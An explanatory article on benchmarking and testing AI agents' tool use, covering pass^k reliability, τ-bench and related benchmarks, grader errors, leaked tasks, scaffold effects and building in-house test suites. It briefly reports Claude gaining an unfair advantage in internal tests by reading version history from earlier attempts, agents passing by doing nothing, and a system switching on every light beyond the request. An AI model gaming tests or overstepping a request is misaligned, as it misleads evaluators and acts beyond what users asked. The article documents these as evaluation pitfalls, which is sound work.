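The 0 in the last row is a rough estimate for one task, because an agent with a true success rate of 75% would succeed eight times in a row about 10% of the time. Such errors average out over many tasks. Raising 0.75 to the power k would avoid the zero, but this gives estimates that are too high on average.

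In 2024 the best model on τ-bench, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its prompt, the retail score fell by only 4.4 points, while the airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o had apparently been solving most of its retail tasks by common sense. In less than a year the best models passed 80% in retail, Sierra reported, and Anthropic had begun to discuss pass^k in its model documentation.

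Newer benchmarks have taken over the measure, and it separates current models well. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the last two rows, are almost equal on a single run. But Gemini's successes fall mostly on the same tasks each time, while Kimi's are scattered, and Kimi solved no task in all eight runs. A developer could give Gemini the tasks it reliably solves and leave the others to people, but would have no task to safely give Kimi. Claude Opus 5.5 also solves some tasks reliably. If it had the same 69% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 5% of the time,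 but the measured figure is 44%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs and second on pass^20, at 46.9%. These pass^20 figures are slightly too high because the paper uses a simpler estimator than the one above. For example, it gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

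### Customers with tools, documents and telephones

In τ-bench, only the agent can use tools. In real customer support, though, the agent often asks the customer to do things, so *τ²-Bench* (2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the agent can look up the customer's record, but only the customer, who holds the phone, can call `toggle_airplane_mode()`. Half of the 30 customer tools read the phone's status, and the other half change it. The agent has to work out what is wrong from what the customer reports and then explain what to press. The tools also make the simulated customer more predictable, since what it can do to the phone no longer depends on free text alone.

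Strong text models now do well on these older tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning solved about 85% of the 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released on 18 March 2026, according to its co-developer Barres, raised the difficulty in two ways.

The first addition, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is a bank whose rules the agent has to find for itself. It has 698 documents on the bank's products and procedures, about 195,000 tokens (word fragments) in total, and 97 tasks that each need, on average, 18.6 of those documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only as function signatures somewhere in the documents, so it doesn't know that it can, say, issue a particular kind of credit until it has read the right page. The grader again compares the final database with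 a target.

The documents often contradict what the customer asks for. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and wants a card frozen, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, and many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them.

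At publication, GPT-5.2 had the highest single-run score, 25.5%. The highest pass^4 of any set-up was 13.4%. Even when the researchers put exactly the right documents into the context, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the problem. When the models had no documents, they averaged about 2%, which shows that the tasks depend on the documents rather than general knowledge of banks.

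Scores have since doubled. GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% by May 2026, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), a summary of Sierra's work. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent testing company's leaderboard, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. With 97 tasks, each is worth about one percentage point, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and may use different settings from Sierra's, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling. The best agents still fail about half of these tasks on a single try.

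For the second addition, Ray and colleagues turned the 278 older tasks into phone calls and tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. With clean audio and a caller who never interrupts, the three models solved 31% to 51% of the tasks. With background noise, varied accents, interruptions and a poor connection, they solved 26% to 38%. Accents greatly reduced the performance of xAI's model but barely affected Google's. Many of the failures happened at the start of the call, when the agent has to identify the customer. If it mishears one letter of an email address, the lookup fails and the agent can't complete the rest of the task.

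Sierra's *τ-voice*, the company's own account of the test, describes the tasks, tools and evaluator as identical to those in the text version, which is almost right. The database check is the same, but Ray and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent told the caller the required facts, because spoken numbers take too many forms for string matching. The gap between voice and text calls for caution mainly because the 85% comes from a model that can reason without a time limit before replying. Text models without reasoning solve about 54% of tasks, so the best voice models on clean audio were already close to them. In May 2026, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap in about eight months.

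### Many tools, and facts in the answer

The τ benchmarks use simulated companies with a few dozen tools each. An agent connected to several MCP servers often has to choose among tools that do similar things. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 36 real servers and 220 tools, including web search, maps, Notion, Slack, GitHub and financial data. People wrote its 1,000 tasks without naming any tool in the request, and most tasks need three to six calls across more than one server. The agent gets 10 to 25 tools per task. Three to seven are necessary, and the rest include 5 to 10 plausible distractors, typically from the same servers.

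All the tasks are read-only so that test runs don't change anything on live services. A state-based check would have nothing to compare, so grading is based on the final answer. Each task's author splits the correct answer into separate claims. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper) marks each claim as correct (1), partly correct (0.5), or wrong or missing (0), and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75.

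In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the start date and location of their own most engaging ad campaign. The reference answer has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie for first place, their start dates, and their locations. GLM 4.5 found the paper, searched one data store for the campaigns, found nothing and stopped, although the data was in Notion, which it had the tools to search. It scored 0.4 and failed. GPT-5 found everything, including the tie.

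The 0.75 threshold is lenient enough to matter to users. An answer can get one of five claims completely wrong and still pass with a score of 0.8, so an agent that reported false start dates here would count as successful. But the threshold has little effect on comparisons between models, whose order stayed stable when the researchers tried 0.65 and 0.85. The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 78% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks.

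Bandi and colleagues also had the judge assign each failed task one main cause. Averaged over 13 models, 56.7% of failures came from tool use and 30.3% from misunderstanding or abandoning the task. The most common single failure was making no tool call at all (36.0%), followed by stopping after part of the job (25.8%) and using wrong parameters (14.2%). Flawed reasoning about the results was rare. The researchers conclude that models fail more because they don't notice that a tool is needed or don't persist until the job is done than because they lack skill in using the tools. Xu and colleagues also found many missed calls in single requests, which fits this conclusion. But the average in *MCP-Atlas* counts models that passed fewer than one task in ten as much as the stronger ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, tool use caused 47.5% of failures, and misunderstood or unfinished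 tasks caused 36.0%. The mix of causes is probably different again in models released since then.

When the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%. Later that year, three models scored above 85% on the leaderboard of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark: Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. These scores are not directly comparable with the February result because Scale AI changed the test in April 2026. It upgraded the judge, began to retry calls that failed because of a temporary tool fault, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls per task. The turn limit had favored models that make several calls in parallel over models that make one at a time.

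Scale AI rescored the models already on its board under the new rules, so we can estimate how much the rule change raised scores. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose 7.5 points, from 62.3% to 69.8%, though its reasoning setting may have differed between the runs. Measured from 69.8%, the best score has risen by about 18 points in less than a year, which is still a large improvement. The order of the top three models is less certain because each score has a margin of about two points either way, and their ranges overlap.

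## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A margin of error like the two points on the MCP-Atlas leaderboard covers chance variation but not grading errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) checked for such errors on four benchmarks. Three experts read the traces of 496 runs and judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 runs, or 18.5%.

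| Benchmark | Main grading method | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | database state, required facts in the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, claim by claim | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | AST matching, state of the simulated service | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge with a rubric it writes itself | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Programs and LLM judges both made many mistakes, so switching from one to the other would not be enough to fix the grading. The error rates are rough because the researchers ran only one model on each benchmark, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three. A model that behaves differently might cause more or fewer grading errors. The experts can also be wrong, since the review took less than 11 minutes of expert time per run.

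Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, so an error rate of 18.5% shifts scores by less than 18.5 points. On τ²-Bench Retail, the grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, according to the experts, so the model's score was about 4.5 points too low.

### Right answers that fail, and idle agents that pass

In one τ²-Bench run, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. It gave the total as $708, which was correct, since the two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain the string "1628". That figure included flights the customer was cancelling. (The paper files this case under Retail, though it is clearly an airline task.)

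BFCL can fail a run over differences in state that don't matter to the user. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, it failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the state didn't match the reference. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a required step. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or the run ended before the agent could correct an early mistake. Liu and Han also confirmed by hand that 31 multi-turn items have faulty reference answers.

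The opposite error can happen when the correct final state is the same as the starting state. In another τ²-Bench run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the database was unchanged, which matched the final state specified for the task.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, slightly more than GPT-4o's 35%. It passed tasks that ask for something the policy forbids, because a good agent would refuse and also leave the database unchanged. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for this test, and a score of 40% would be very weak evidence of ability.

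### When the judge writes its own rubric

LiveMCPBench, which had the highest error rate, has 95 tasks that agents solve with tools from MCP servers. Its default grader calls a language model twice per task. In the first call, the model lists key points a good run should cover, and in the second, it decides whether the run covered them. People wrote reference steps for the tasks, but the grader uses these only if the first call fails. Two runs of the same task can therefore be graded on different criteria. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the model the benchmark's paper recommends.

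Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This looks alarming, but much of it is what one would expect from a test with 95 tasks. If each verdict were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of a pass, the standard deviation would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047$$

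At this mean, independent random variation can produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. The measured 5.4 is slightly higher, but an estimate from 23 runs has an error of about 0.8 points, so the gap means little. With a standard deviation of 4.7, the best and worst of 23 runs would typically lie about 18 points apart, close to the observed 18.9.

The result is still a bad sign for the benchmark. Variation from chance alone reaches its maximum of 4.7 only if every task is equally uncertain. Usually a model solves some tasks every time and others never, which makes the total vary less. A value this high suggests either that most verdicts were close to coin tosses or that something shifted whole runs at once. The reruns can't be used to tell how much of this came from the judge, because the agent's behavior varied too. To find out, researchers would have to save one set of traces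 and have the judge score it repeatedly.

If two models are run only once each, a gap of less than 14 points between their scores could easily be chance, whatever causes the variation. Each score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and 14 points is two standard deviations.

Scores on larger tests vary less from run to run, but they still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. The researchers warn that a reported improvement of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

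### A stricter design

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking facts with a program first and using a language model to judge only what the program can't check. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, a program inspects the sandbox after each turn to see, for example, whether a file exists or a calendar event is in place. A language model then judges qualities such as whether the agent's confirmation to the user was adequate, but it can't overturn a failed check. If a call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark counts repaired calls separately from those that succeed on the first attempt.

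Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), which covered 70 tasks and six models. The agreement rate for the four audited benchmarks together was 81.5%. This comparison can't show how much Tool-Veritas's design helped, because the two rates come from different tasks and mostly different models, and the researchers were testing their own benchmark. The 70 tasks were also fairly easy for most of the models. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

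Tool-Veritas's errors are more encouraging than its agreement rate. It failed all 55 runs that the experts failed, and its only mistakes were 19 runs that it wrongly failed. If an agent issues refunds, a false pass is more dangerous than a false fail. But strictness can distort a ranking. The experts passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 on 66 tasks each, while Tool-Veritas passed Claude on 66 and MiniMax on 62.

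### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Even a perfect grader gives a wrong result if the task is faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to search the traces for possible grading errors, and checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

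Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable because the search had started from tasks that agents failed. The two averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of only about 2% on the 25 faulty tasks. Very hard tasks could also produce a score that low, so the main evidence that these tasks are broken is the manual check. *SABER* (2025), by Cuadron and colleagues, had already independently reported many of the same faults.

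Benchmark developers have since made corrections. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton, now publishes results on a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives reasons for dropping the other 24, such as answer keys with wrong passenger details or with cancellations that the policy forbids. Sierra made more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and telecom domains for τ³-Bench, according to a guide by the software vendor Future AGI. Many of the fixes came from outside Sierra, and its announcement of τ³-Bench credits an audit by Amazon in particular.

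Benchmarks outside customer service have the same problem. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work in a command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, and the score of one well-known coding agent rose by 12.1%. An older score on any of these tests may depend as much on flaws in the tasks as on the agent's ability.

Leaked test tasks can inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in τ-bench's official code. The code included an agent that sees a few worked examples before it starts, and some of those examples were tasks from the test. The HAL team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when an automated search of the traces exposed the leak. HAL removed the results on 8 December 2025, according to the changelog on its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

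The scores alone would not have revealed the leak. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) later compared HAL's standard agent with the one that had the leak, on the same tasks. The one with the leak did better with five models and worse with four. Agents with web access can also find a benchmark's official answers online. Kapoor and colleagues counted eight such cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research.

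### The same model with different software around it

HAL's airline leaderboard lists OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, in first place with 56% and again in 24th place with 18%. The difference is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The higher score comes from a scaffold written for τ-bench, and the lower one from HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Over nine models, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower on tasks that involve the database, which might suggest that general-purpose scaffolds make agents much less accurate.

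Liu traced this gap to the grader. τ-bench grades a conversation only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL recorded these ungraded conversations as failures. The grader had run on 98% of conversations with the specialised scaffold but only 51% with the general-purpose one. When Liu graded the rest from the saved calls, the general-purpose scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

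Most of that gain came from tasks that only read data, which an agent passes as long as it changes nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers reproduced the problem and added a warning to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the old scores in place.

Sometimes the software around a model prevents any of its calls from being counted. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested a small Qwen coding model on BFCL with two adapters, the code that presents the tools to the model and reads calls out of its text. The same model scored 0.00 on simple Python calls with one adapter and 0.96 with the other, and most of the output that scored zero contained calls in valid JSON. A smaller mismatch can also lower a score. In a BFCL-style set-up that *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) examined,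 the scorer rejected a correct call if the model labelled the function `function_name` instead of `name`.

If scaffolds matter this much, a leaderboard may rank complete systems well and models badly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would hold up fully under new test conditions. Fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99. The underlying models scored anywhere from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. In simplified notation, their measure for models is:

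$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{T}{n_t} + \dfrac{S}{n_s} + \dfrac{E}{n_t n_s}}$$

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation due to some models suiting certain tasks, S is the variation due to some models suiting certain scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. The terms with T and E shrink as the number of tasks (n_t) grows, but the term with S shrinks only with more scaffolds (n_s). HAL has two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of HAL's model rankings by at most about 0.10.

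### Who ran the test, and with which version?

Scores that companies report for their own models are hard to compare because each company chooses its own settings. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier results for HAL's nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their selected models with the same scaffold. The "high" reasoning setting also differs between companies, and a hosting company may replace a model without changing its name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1 on the day a new version came out.

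Independent reruns sometimes support published scores. In a τ²-Bench rerun from Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests, GPT-5 scored 82.5% in retail, 58.0% in airline and 93.9% in telecom, compared with 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8% on the official leaderboard. All three differences are within the rerun's margin of error, even though it used one attempt per task instead of four and didn't limit the number of messages. According to Inspect Evals, its results for the newer banking tasks are not comparable with the official ones, because its agents search the documents in a different way.

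Scores also depend on the version of the grader. Release 1.0.0 of τ²-Bench changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts flipped. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A bug in the regrading command had a much larger effect on four files of telecom runs. The command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

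### What to ask of a published score

If a company reports that its new agent solves 84% of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and a rival solves 80%, its lead is two tasks. A single run at 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a buyer would first need to know how many times the company ran each agent. If it ran each only once, the lead is almost no evidence that the new agent is better.

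The buyer should then ask which release of the tasks and the grader produced each number, and whether both agents had the same tools, step limit and reasoning effort. If the rival's 80% comes from an old leaderboard, it may include tasks that nobody could pass. The score of a do-nothing agent on the same version and the share of runs that the grader scored are also useful. If the benchmark uses an LLM judge, the company should be able to say which model it was and how often its verdicts matched people's.

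The most useful thing a buyer can request is the traces. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them along with their scores, restricting access where privacy or trade secrets require it. Reading even 20 failed runs and 20 passed ones would give the buyer a fair chance of spotting a common fault, such as an error in the answer key or an agent that passes by doing nothing.

Large score differences are more reliable. Liu found these errors but still considers leaderboards usable as rough guides, because none of the errors changed which generation of models was stronger. A buyer can reasonably use leaderboards to rule out weak models, but a gap of a few points is not a good basis for choosing between the top three.

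## How do developers test the tool calls of their own agents?

The online shop needs its own test suite, a collection of cases that it can run again after every change. A public benchmark doesn't measure how the agent will handle the shop's three tools and refund policy. The suite tests the tool descriptions and the runtime as well as the model, since a vague description or a runtime bug can also cause a customer to receive the wrong amount.

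### Collecting cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Many teams put off building a test set because they think they need hundreds of cases. A small set is enough early on, when a single change to the agent often has a large effect, but detecting smaller effects takes more cases. The shop could draw its first tasks from its complaints inbox and from what its staff already check by hand before a release.

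Each case needs a request, a starting state for the shop's data and an expected outcome. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. "Treat the customer fairly" fails this test, while "refund €18.50 on order A-1042 and nothing else" passes. Writing a reference solution that passes every grader also helps, because it proves the case is solvable. If a strong model attempts a case many times and always fails, the case is probably broken.

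The wording of a test task can reveal which tool call the agent should make. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example of a weak task that asks the agent to search the payment logs for a named event and customer number, which nearly specifies the call. In the stronger version, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether anyone else was affected.

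### Cases that need no call

Suppose the shop has 100 cases. In 85 of them the agent should call a tool, and in the other 15 it should answer a question, ask for an order number or decline. The results look like this:

| | Agent calls | Agent doesn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Call needed (85) | 84 | 1 |
| No call needed (15) | 6 | 9 |

The usual measures are all high:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{84+9}{100} = 93\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{84}{84+6} = 93.3\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{84}{85} = 98.8\%$$

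Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were needed, and recall is the share of needed calls that it made. The agent made a call in 6 (40%) of the 15 cases that needed none. These errors have little effect on the other measures because the suite contains so few such cases. An agent that called a tool every time would still get 85% accuracy and perfect recall.

The accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the shop's real customers needed no tool call, the agent's accuracy would fall to 79%. The 40% is a rough estimate, since with 15 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 64%. The shop should write more cases that need no call before trying to measure an improvement.

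A test suite that checks only whether an agent searches when it should can lead developers to build an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its Claude app, so the team included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

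None of these measures covers the arguments, which OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* treats as a separate test from the choice of tool.

### What a deployed system showed

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. Wactorz uses language models for five jobs, from sorting requests to writing code. In one of them, the model turns a request like "turn off the TV" into commands for real devices. Of the 116 test requests for this job, 77 were possible and 39 named a device that the building didn't have, so the right output was an empty list. The four weakest models failed in very different ways:

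| Model | Overall accuracy | Correct on possible requests | Acted on impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 77% | 66.7% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0% | 78% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 26% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B were only five points apart in overall accuracy, but one operated some other device almost every time a user named a missing one, and the other mostly did nothing. The smallest model returned an empty list for all 116 requests and still got a third of them right. Larger models largely avoided both problems, with Gemma4 12B scoring 95.7% overall and Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 99.1%.

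Restricting the output to devices that exist would not have fixed this. Of the 70 commands the models issued in response to impossible requests, 53 already named a real device in the building, but not the one the user had asked for.

The best model also differed from job to job. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote correct code in 94% of cases but sorted requests less accurately than five of the seven small models that ran locally. The sorting test had only 36 cases, so that gap may be due to chance. The gap in writing code is better established, because the best all-round local model solved 40 of 50 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 solved all 50. A developer who tested only whole conversations would not have learned which jobs a cheaper model could do.

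### Which grader for which check?

After an agent handles a complaint about a broken mug, a program can check that the payment records contain one refund of €18.50. An LLM judge can check whether the agent's reply explained the refund clearly, which is hard to check with code. A person could check both, but not after every change to the agent. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people mainly to confirm that the judges are right.

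Experts have caught some LLM judges making mistakes on public benchmarks, so developers have reason to test their own. OpenAI warns that LLM judges favor longer answers and can be influenced by the order of two answers. It recommends asking judges for a pass or fail, or for a choice between two answers. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting it return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

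According to OpenAI's guide, which names models from 2025, strong LLM judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But choosing between two answers is different from judging a refund, so the shop would learn more by grading a few dozen of its own traces by hand and comparing its grades with the judge's.

Developers do not all agree on whether to grade only the outcome or also the path that led to it. Anthropic usually prefers to grade the outcome, as most benchmarks for long tasks do, because tests that require a fixed order of calls break too easily. By contrast, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives an example test that asks for the weather in Mountain View and fails the agent if it doesn't call web search, whatever its answer.

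I think both are right, for different kinds of steps.

The weather answer could be right by luck, and skipping an identity check, like skipping the confirmation in τ-bench, does not change the outcome, so the grader has to check the steps the agent took. Anthropic's example suite for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, a refund of at most 100, and a call that sends a confirmation. It also checks that the refund went through. The shop could similarly require the identity check and let the agent look up orders any number of times.

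Checking an agent's intermediate steps also helps developers locate mistakes. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes attaching scores or labels to the full log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. For example, if a customer gets no refund, a graded trace can show that the agent looked up the wrong order three steps earlier, which a check of the outcome alone would miss.

### Mocked, sandboxed and live tools

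The shop can't pay out real money every time it runs its test suite. The simplest substitute is a mock, a stand-in for `issue_refund` that returns a prepared result. Mocks are fast and make it easy to simulate rare events, such as a payment request that times out. But a mock that always returns "refunded" will do so even when the agent tries to refund €1,850 for a mug. A sandboxed copy of the shop's system, with its own database and the real refund rules, would reject that request because it exceeds the order total.

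Every run should start from a fresh copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Each case also needs several runs, so that developers can measure pass^k as well as the average success rate. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, can repeat each case, run tools in a sandbox, and apply a new grader to saved logs without running the agent again.

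Some faults appear only with live tools. After their offline tests, Kasnesis and colleagues sent 46 requests to a real installation and had a person judge what happened. The system handled 40 correctly when a hosted frontier model did every job, 39 when the hosted model did only the planning and code writing, and 36 when it used only local models. The second setup cost 28% as much as the first.

Of the 26 simplest requests, 25 succeeded with hosted device control and 24 with local control. Kasnesis and colleagues point out that this matches the gap of about four points in their offline test. This is weak support for the offline result, since a difference of one case in 26 would also fit many other gaps, and the single judge knew which configuration was running.

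The individual failures are more informative. One of the framework's functions was supposed to return recent sensor readings but always returned an empty list, so programs that used it correctly kept reading zero. A mock based on the documentation would have hidden this bug. In another case, a user asked for the lights to come on when the living-room door opened, but the house had no door sensor. The local configurations reported this, while the fully hosted system switched on every light.

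### Reading the traces

A defect in the test can exaggerate a newer model's gain in score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, found what looked like a large gain for a newer model. The traces showed that the model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

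A low score can be just as misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had results nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the grading.

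Husain and Shankar (2026) draw a similar lesson in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. In their experience helping more than 50 companies, testing tools lead developers to adopt generic metrics and full automation before they have looked at their own data. A general helpfulness score, for instance, might never reveal that the shop's agent sometimes refunds the teapot instead of the mug.

### When the tool description is the problem

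If the same odd argument appears in many runs, the cause may be the tool's schema. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, it noticed that the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description, without changing the model.

Anthropic, like OpenAI with its intern test, advises developers to write tool descriptions for a newcomer and to explain any special formats and terms they take for granted. The parameter name `user_id` is better than `user`, which could refer to a name, an email address or a number. Frequent calls with invalid arguments suggest that a tool's description should be clearer or include an example. Tools with overlapping purposes can confuse the model, and a single tool that gathers a customer's recent orders and notes may work better than three separate lookups.

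Tool results need similar care. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer mistakes when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or even simple numbers. OpenAI gives the example of a result that reads "on: 123", where "on" stands for order number.

Evidence of how much improving tool descriptions helps is limited. Anthropic had Claude rewrite its internal tools for Slack and Asana, and accuracy improved on tasks that weren't used in the rewriting. This is a fair test of the rewritten tools, but Claude could change their code as well as their descriptions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Anthropic also credits "precise refinements to tool descriptions" for a record score by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, but it gives no comparison in which only the descriptions changed. Some effects also depend on the model, such as whether the service's name works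 better at the start or the end of a tool's name, so a developer has to test them.

### Running the suite again

A new model, a reworded prompt or a changed schema can break something that used to work. For this reason, Anthropic separates two kinds of test suite. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and any drop is a warning. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent still mostly fails, which leaves room to measure progress. A task can move to the regression suite once the agent has mastered it. Tests with planted hostile instructions also belong among those that developers rerun.

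Developers can draw new test cases from an agent's use in production. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reviews a fictional company before an acquisition. People and a language model comment on the agent's traces, a program turns the comments into tests, and a coding agent proposes changes to the first agent's instructions and tools. OpenAI suggests that a developer approve each change at first. That seems wise, because a language model helps write the tests and could build its own misunderstanding into them.

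The testing software can change as well. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company made existing tests on its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the platform to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps the tests in a file next to the application's code and can run them automatically whenever the code changes. OpenAI also tells developers to validate any LLM judge they recreate there before relying on it.

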